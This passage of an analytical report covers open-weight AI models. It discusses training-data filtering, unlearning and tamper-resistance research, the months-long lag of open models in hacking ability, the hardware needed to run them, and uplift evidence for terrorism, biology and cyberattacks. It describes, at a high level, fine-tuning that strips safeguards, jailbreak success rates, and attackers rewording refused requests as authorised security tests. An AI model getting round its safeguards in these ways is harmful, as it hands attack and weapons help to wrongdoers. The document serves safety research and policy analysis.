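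Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, but at regular intervals during training they showed the model some of them and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. In a model with about a billion weights, restoring the lost ability then took 20 times as much further training as it did with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with size. The model also lost some of its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep.

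Even so, restoring the ability took only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's training data. With filtering alone, it took about 100,000. These figures are far below the 300 million in the O'Brien experiment, but the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested models with expert questions. A model may learn the style and vocabulary of a subject long before it can answer questions correctly. Until researchers agree on a measure, a claim that one safeguard is twenty times stronger than another is weak evidence of how well it would protect anyone.

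Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. Further training restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The viral sequences needed for this training are mostly public, so the shortage of material that O'Brien and colleagues rely on does not exist here. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to design a dangerous virus.

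### One training run, two models

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good use for it. A developer could train one model with the dangerous subject and another without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject and trained the model to store its knowledge of that subject mainly there. Deleting the module then removes most of that knowledge. Their main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With a module deleted, the model performed much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out, and this held for models with up to 5 billion weights. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and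 offer the full model to approved researchers through a service.

The deleted knowledge was also about as hard to recover as filtered knowledge. But the researchers allowed only about half a million tokens of further training, which they describe as a limited attack, and they expect a larger one to partly succeed. The method also requires the developer to decide before training which subjects are dangerous.

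### When an ignorant model can look things up

Someone who cannot easily retrain a model to restore knowledge filtered from its training data can instead include that knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models in the O'Brien experiment did well on 1,000 biology questions when each question came with a summary of the relevant paper. Many people now connect models to search engines, so such information may be easy to supply.

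This weakness is less serious if the model only repeats what it finds, because the user could have run the same search, and more serious if it can combine sources, notice errors and adapt a procedure to the equipment at hand. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

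A safeguard called circuit breaking helped prevent models from using dangerous information in texts they were given. It scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Filtering and circuit breaking together withstood more kinds of attack than either did alone, but none of the defended models withstood retraining combined with supplied texts.

### Removing knowledge after training

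Circuit breaking is one of many "unlearning" techniques, which suppress knowledge in a finished model. Most of them train the model on two sets of text, disrupting the internal patterns it uses to process the dangerous set and preserving those it uses for the harmless set. Unlearning takes far less computing than filtering because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model from the beginning, and it can deal with a danger that nobody foresaw.

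So far, safeguards designed to survive modification have not lasted. Casper and colleagues find that inventors of these techniques often report that they resist hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test them, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. Techniques that do better tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a leading unlearning technique took one-thirteenth as much retraining as undoing the removal of medical tokens from the training data.

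The likely reason is that a model doesn't store a subject in one place. Unlearning blocks the usual ways of accessing the knowledge but leaves much of it intact, so a little retraining makes it accessible again. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that no technique applied after training can completely remove some kinds of knowledge.

### Training a model to resist tampering

During safety training, the developer's software can also repeatedly simulate someone altering the model, then adjust the weights so that the model would still behave safely after the alteration. This takes a lot of computation because a realistic simulation has many steps, and older methods had to run a new one for every adjustment.

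*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), mostly by researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, describes a method that needs less computation because it uses each simulated attack for many adjustments. In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the method cut the rate of harmful answers after tampering by 53% to 68% compared with the next best defence. The researchers did the tampering in those tests with one of their three sets of harmful examples. With another set, the defended model still gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests in one test, against 76% for a model with ordinary safety training. The method is an improvement, but how well it works depends heavily on what the attacker does, which the developer cannot control.

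### TamperBench

Researchers who invent a defence usually test it themselves, each using different attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same tests, subjecting each to nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had specially defended.

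The researchers scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because tampering can ruin a model. Without it, the version of one model rated most harmful would have been one whose score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%, and its answers would probably have been of little practical use.

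All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored similarly or higher in smaller trials, so their larger size did not protect them.

The most successful of the five defended versions lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any tampering, it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would choose a model that has lost so much ability when an undefended one is free.

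The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full range of tampering. Some helped against weaker attempts. After careful tuning, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the tampering was brief and used few harmful examples. Another defended Llama version lost somewhat less of its safety when the further training was innocent. Such defences could therefore prevent accidents and discourage amateurs, but they would not stop skilled people from altering models and publishing them for others to use.

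TamperBench tested only whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so its results are not evidence against filtering. Nobody has yet tested filtered models as broadly.

### Why biology is easier than hacking

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise, comes from a small share of the data, and is of little use to most people. Parts of virology meet all three conditions. A model trained without material on modifying viruses can still write software, summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis. The specialists who need the missing knowledge are few enough that a developer could vet each one.

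Hacking meets none of these conditions. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and it is spread through ordinary code, manuals and discussions among programmers. Filtering out enough of it to hinder attackers would also leave the model poor at programming, which is among the things customers most want from it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem.

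The cybersecurity module in the experiment by Roland and colleagues may not be a solution. It held what the model had learned from research papers on security, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers. The rest of the model had still learned from a large collection of ordinary code, and a capable model might work out a good deal about attacks from that alone.

Some harms require no special knowledge. Any model that can write a polite letter from a bank can write a fraudulent one, and any model with a large vocabulary can write threats. Developers want the model to refuse such requests, and filtering its training data does little to achieve that. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than models that had seen more of it. They suggest that a model has to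 encounter bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas it can't recite a technical fact it never saw. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. If it is right, filtering would barely affect the fraud and harassment that many users of unrestricted tools have in mind.

### What would change the debate

The most persuasive evidence for lasting safeguards would be a failed attempt by well-funded outsiders to restore the knowledge that filtering kept out of a model. They would need a filtered model close in size to the leading open-weight ones, a free choice of methods, search tools, and time to gather their own training material. They would also have to measure how much the model helps with practical work, which multiple-choice scores predict poorly. If they could not bring it near the level of an unfiltered model, the case for withholding weights on biological grounds would be much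 weaker. Governments that require tests before release could then accept such a result as a reason to allow publication.

How much it costs to remove a safeguard matters as much as whether it can be removed. Because one group can publish its altered copy for everyone, removal would have to cost more than anyone willing to share the model would spend, or nearly as much as getting the same ability in some other way. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rose with the size of their protein models, and they think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. The evidence on this trend is mixed. The share of the original training needed to undo filtering grew with size in those models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's language models.

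If outsiders cheaply restored the knowledge in a large filtered model, developers could no longer cite filtering to justify publishing models with dangerous biological abilities. Attention would probably turn to the training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models predicted the proteins of a particular family of viruses well only after training on data from that family. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore help keep dangerous abilities out of future models, although it would not affect sequences that are already public.

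## How soon do advanced abilities reach models anyone can run?

Filtering training data does little to prevent hacking, so the main protection against a model with advanced hacking skills is for its developer to keep it closed. That protection lasts until somebody publishes an equally skilled open-weight model. Defenders can repair most of what the closed model could attack if open models trail closed ones by years, but only the most urgent problems if the gap is months.

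Recent estimates of the lag in hacking ability mostly fall between four and seven months. These estimates mainly concern models too large for a home computer, so such abilities take even longer to reach computers that ordinary people own.

### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on one set of tasks, so it was four months behind on those tasks. Comparing it with a later closed model of the same ability would make the lag look too short.

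Often the two models have not taken the same tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, compares such models using item response theory, a method also used to mark school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model on one scale. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance would improve to about 91%. Researchers can then convert a gap in points into time. On a general index from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model 7 points behind them is about six months behind.

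Other developers catch up partly because training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer that starts six months after another needs about two-fifths as much computing to reach the same level.

### The British study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison is least certain at the expert level, where the danger is greatest, because only eight of the tasks were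 that hard.

The institute also ran longer tests on simulated networks. The main one is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. The published lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model of the time, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

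The open models were also cheaper. A run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone renting machines might pay more or less. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

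The simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute treats results from these networks as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks because there were fewer networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

The study's timing is a bigger limitation, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. The institute did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

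### Did open models match the April jump?

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports joint tests of the model, which was released in July. In a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

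The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model is given each flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

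UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because they ran only a few kinds of test. They also switched off the closed models' service safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, so a criminal could be better off with a weaker open model well before open models catch up on these tests.

GLM-5.3 followed in August and came much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, reports that the model produced 50 working browser exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 410 attempts. Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this task was about four months. CAISI also estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out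 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But government testers broadly agree with Anthropic about the model's ability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and Japan's AI Safety Institute scored it above Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

The Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. In the institute's first run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2. The logs showed that the model had submitted no code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mostly to do with how the testing software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it, and the score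 rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings. Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22, but the institute did not retest it, so the settings may account for some of the gap between it and GLM-5.3.

A low score can therefore mean that the testers set the model up badly, and attackers can keep trying other settings. Scores for the same model also vary between tests. GLM-5.2 has scored from 17.5% to 24% on ExploitBench, so small differences in score are a poor basis for estimating how many months one model is behind another.

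ExploitBench also makes hacking look easier than it is. It runs V8 without the browser's other protections, and the flaws are public, so a model may have seen solutions during training. The security company Irregular found a similar problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models also use remembered code, so it isn't clear whether this makes the lag look longer or shorter.

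Irregular's own tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is further behind closed models on long attacks. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The British study also found a longer lag on long attacks than on short tasks.

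A later estimate is less favourable to GLM-5.3 than CAISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
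| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may have shortened since 2025, but the estimates for GLM-5.3 overlap with the older range, so there is little evidence of a continuing trend. The evidence that an open model can improve very quickly is clearer. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says all the gains came from further training. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious category of attack on ExploitBench for eight flaws, while GLM-5.2, announced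 two months earlier, never reached it.

### How weak were GLM-5.3's safeguards?

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which included no stated criminal purpose.

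Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. That is true for people who use the model as released, but stronger refusals would have made less difference to anyone who downloaded a copy with the safeguards removed.

### What it takes to run a large model

A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. It argues that governments should therefore put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into securing their systems. That may be right in the long run, but although anyone can download GLM-5.3 today, very few people have a desktop computer that can run it.

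The main obstacle to running a model locally is memory. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes. Compressing the weights to 8 bits halves this, and compressing them to 4 bits halves it again. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 is about as large.

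| Model size | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 750 billion weights | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB |

These figures cover only the weights. The model needs more memory to keep track of a conversation, and a long hacking session can use a lot of it.

After compression, the smaller model fits on many ordinary laptops. Even uncompressed, it fits on a good gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. That card could hold less than a tenth of the larger model's most compressed version.

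CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors and checked that the compression had not noticeably harmed the model. One of the processors it used, Nvidia's H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than five. A server with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy one, and many more people could rent one for tens of dollars an hour.

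A cheaper option is a desktop computer that Apple sold in 2025 for about $9,500, whose 512 gigabytes of memory are enough for the 4-bit version. A prosperous enthusiast could afford one, but the model would run far more slowly than on a server and less accurately than the 8-bit version. Speed matters for hacking because a model may take hundreds of steps. The Japanese institute's 41 tasks took GLM-5.3 more than 74 hours in total and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 per task.

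Most people who want to use GLM-5.3 only occasionally will therefore pay less for a service than for a machine. The price is also likely to fall. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If hacking follows the same pattern, the $85 run with Opus would cost $9 to $17 a year later.

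### When a home computer catches up

Small models also improve, so a home user doesn't have to wait for a computer that can hold 750 billion weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the abilities of the best models reach consumer hardware within a year. A copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the delay at 6 to 12 months for a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. That card can hold models with up to about 40 billion weights, roughly one-nineteenth as many as GLM-5.2.

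According to the same analysis, developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The analysis uses four benchmarks, which cover scientific and general knowledge, overall ability and users' preferences between answers, but none tests hacking. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would first run on a gaming computer between October 2026 and April 2027. Those dates are probably too early, particularly for long attacks, on which even the largest open-weight models still trail.

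Advanced abilities take longer to reach phones. The investor Tunguz estimates that 23 months after GPT-4o's release, a phone could run a model as good, but he relies on a single programming test, which is weak evidence of equal ability in general.

Keeping a model closed therefore seems to delay well-equipped groups from running something similar by about half a year, and hobbyists from doing so at home by perhaps a few months more. Defenders can use that time to look for flaws. The organisations that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Until home computers can run such models, customer checks by inference providers and cloud companies could also cover most of the people who use them.

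## How much do unrestricted tools add to what wrongdoers can already do?

Uplift is what a tool adds to one person's abilities, including by saving time or money, and marginal risk is the harm it adds for society. Both depend heavily on what the tool is compared with, which may be a search engine, existing hacking or photo-editing software, or a closed chatbot whose safeguards sometimes fail.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people want to break into a company's network. Ten would succeed with a search engine and ordinary hacking software, 14 with a closed chatbot, and 16 with an equally capable model whose safeguards have been removed. The model without safeguards adds six successes compared with search, but only two compared with the closed chatbot. Judging whether AI makes crime worse requires the comparison with search, while a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights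 or offer it only as a service needs the comparison with the closed chatbot.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this reasoning into a six-step framework for assessing the risk of open-weight models. Assessors should identify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state their assumptions. The researchers applied the framework to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, the risk added by open models was low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake intimate images.

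The conclusion about software flaws was reasonable in early 2024, when the researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models this way. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, which newer open-weight models have made less certain. The framework has held up better, though the researchers acknowledge that it cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

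### The terrorism benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers did not follow up on requests or try again after a refusal. They worded requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research.

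The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they objected but then complied. Changing only the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

A stripped model therefore raises compliance at least fivefold for someone who admits wanting to cause harm, but only about doubles it for someone willing to lie about being a researcher. The real gaps are probably somewhat larger, because the averages appear to include the two stripped models. Two models are also a small sample, though the models in Sokhansanj's larger sample complied with most unsafe requests too.

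Whether a model complies with a harmful request is a poor measure of uplift on its own, because the answer may only repeat what a search engine would have found. The testers used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of responses gave real help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

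"At least one" is an easy threshold to meet when each model answered about 90 requests. The comparison also depends on the quality of the searches, since a person with specialist training or access to private forums might find more. Graders judged only the written answers, so the results do not show how many people could have carried them out. On the other hand, testing with single questions understates what a persistent user could get from an ordinary model, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified.

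### What terrorists would gain

Experts interviewed by the German broadcaster DW pointed out that a would-be terrorist can already find information about weapons online without AI. Tech Against Terrorism replies that a lone person planning an attack may gain more from a long conversation with a model than from one decisive answer. Unlike a web page, the model can correct the person's mistakes, settle their doubts and treat the plan as worthwhile. This form of uplift is plausible, but the benchmark did not measure it because it used only single questions.

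In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. It can speed up producing propaganda and researching targets, but terrorists could already do both. Terrorists tend to adopt technology that is cheap, reliable and readily available. The Provisional IRA, for example, adapted a Swiss timer made to remind drivers that their parking was about to expire. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has still not shown a serious ability to use them.

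Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion. A model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is itself cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can monitor it or take it away. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use such models, but a weaker reason to expect more or deadlier attacks, because they might use the models mostly for tasks like translating leaflets.

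Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025 (*EU TE-SAT 2026*). Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. An attacker with a knife needs little technical information, though encouragement from a chatbot could still matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar conclusion about Islamic State, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time.

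By July, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone plan or carry out terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, according to a launch statement reprinted by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. Some of those attackers might have killed as many people without AI, so the death toll does not measure how much AI added. The totals also cover all kinds of AI tools, not only unrestricted ones.

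The best-known cases involved mainstream products. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a companion chatbot. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him information already available online, along with warnings. Small Wars Journal describes more attackers turning to freely available AI products in 2025. There is little evidence of attackers using unrestricted tools, beyond a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have consulted one.

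### Biology: two trials with different answers

In biology, researchers have tested uplift with controlled trials. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial is a better guide to unrestricted tools than a test of ordinary chatbots would be.

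Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment.

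The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few did that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models tested are now more than a year old.

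*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of those sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

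The two studies are compatible if current models help more with knowledge than with laboratory skill. But they measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failures.

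The review also distinguishes between lone amateurs, organised groups and governments. An amateur may get good advice and still fail in the laboratory, while an organised group can give the same advice to a member with the right training and equipment. Trials of novices working alone may therefore understate how much the tools would help a group. Governments would gain proportionally less because they already employ specialists, but even a small improvement to a state programme could matter a great deal.

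Some developers now use marginal risk to decide whether to release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the company's new model gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material uplift. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the trial involved no laboratory work and had few participants, one of whom was a significant outlier. The company itself says the results are not statistically significant. Comparing each release with the last is also open to the objection Özcan and colleagues raised about gpt-oss, that many small increases in danger can add up.

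The most prominent recent case of possible misuse in biology involved a closed model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. This is some evidence that closed models' safeguards are imperfect, but it does not show how much Claude helped.

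### Cybercrime: many cases, mostly with mainstream models

Hacking has better-documented cases. Starting on 25 September 2026, one hacker used AI agents, which can carry out many steps without supervision, to attack more than 1,200 websites. Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The hacker used DeepSeek models and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and spent about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but Forlini does not mention the hacker removing any safeguards.

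Affiliates of two ransomware groups, which hack organisations to extort money, ran another such operation. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes how commercial models, accessed through a hosting service, carried out the intrusions while a person approved each step. The attackers targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Security researchers found records of 8,257 messages in a directory the attackers had left exposed. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it to look like an authorised security test.

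AI almost certainly helped these attackers, at least by saving labour. But they got that help from mainstream models, so neither case is evidence that a model stripped of its safeguards would have added much. Its main advantages would have been fewer refusals and no company able to close the account.

Google has seen state-backed hackers and cybercrime groups increasingly adopt AI, including systems of several cooperating agents (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Glazzard and colleagues wrote in May that AI had not significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime, but that judgement looks dated after the autumn's attacks.

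### Lambert's argument and the missing records

On 6 October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people who fear open models had made a testable prediction. GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that a leak of Mythos in April would have led to more incidents but no sudden large increase in danger. He also argued that public information links most existing attacks to closed models rather than open ones, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*.

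A run of serious software flaws and break-ins, called "Black October", followed later that month. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, described it as evidence that AI had given attackers an edge. Lambert (2026) then reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" understated the expense and hard work that software companies now faced.

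October was an imperfect test of his argument. A rise in reported flaws partly reflects defenders finding them, and few of the incidents have a known link to a particular model. Some of the predictions were also vague. Anthropic had warned in April that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe", and one quiet month is weak evidence against that.

Lambert points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have had to attract visitors and then use the stolen files before Firefox's maker fixed the flaw. Blanco makes a similar point about Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3's safeguards, which measured whether the model would agree to help with an attack but did not involve running any code.

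The strongest objection to Lambert is that running a model locally leaves no records with any company, so documented cases would mostly involve closed models even if criminals used open and closed models equally. Known cases are therefore poor evidence of which tools criminals prefer.

But the objection is weaker against Lambert's claim about total harm. A hospital that loses access to its files knows it has been attacked, whatever model the attacker used. If stripped models had greatly increased successful attacks, the number of victims should have risen, even if nobody could tell which tool the attackers used. Victims can be slow to discover or report a break-in, so a rise could take months to appear, and one month without one was only modest evidence against a large increase.

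Investigators can also get some evidence without a company's help. The ransomware operators exposed their own records, and police can examine a seized computer. These sources can reveal the use of local models as well as hosted ones. If many such investigations kept finding commercial models, the objection about missing records would become much less persuasive.

### Fraud: the least evidence

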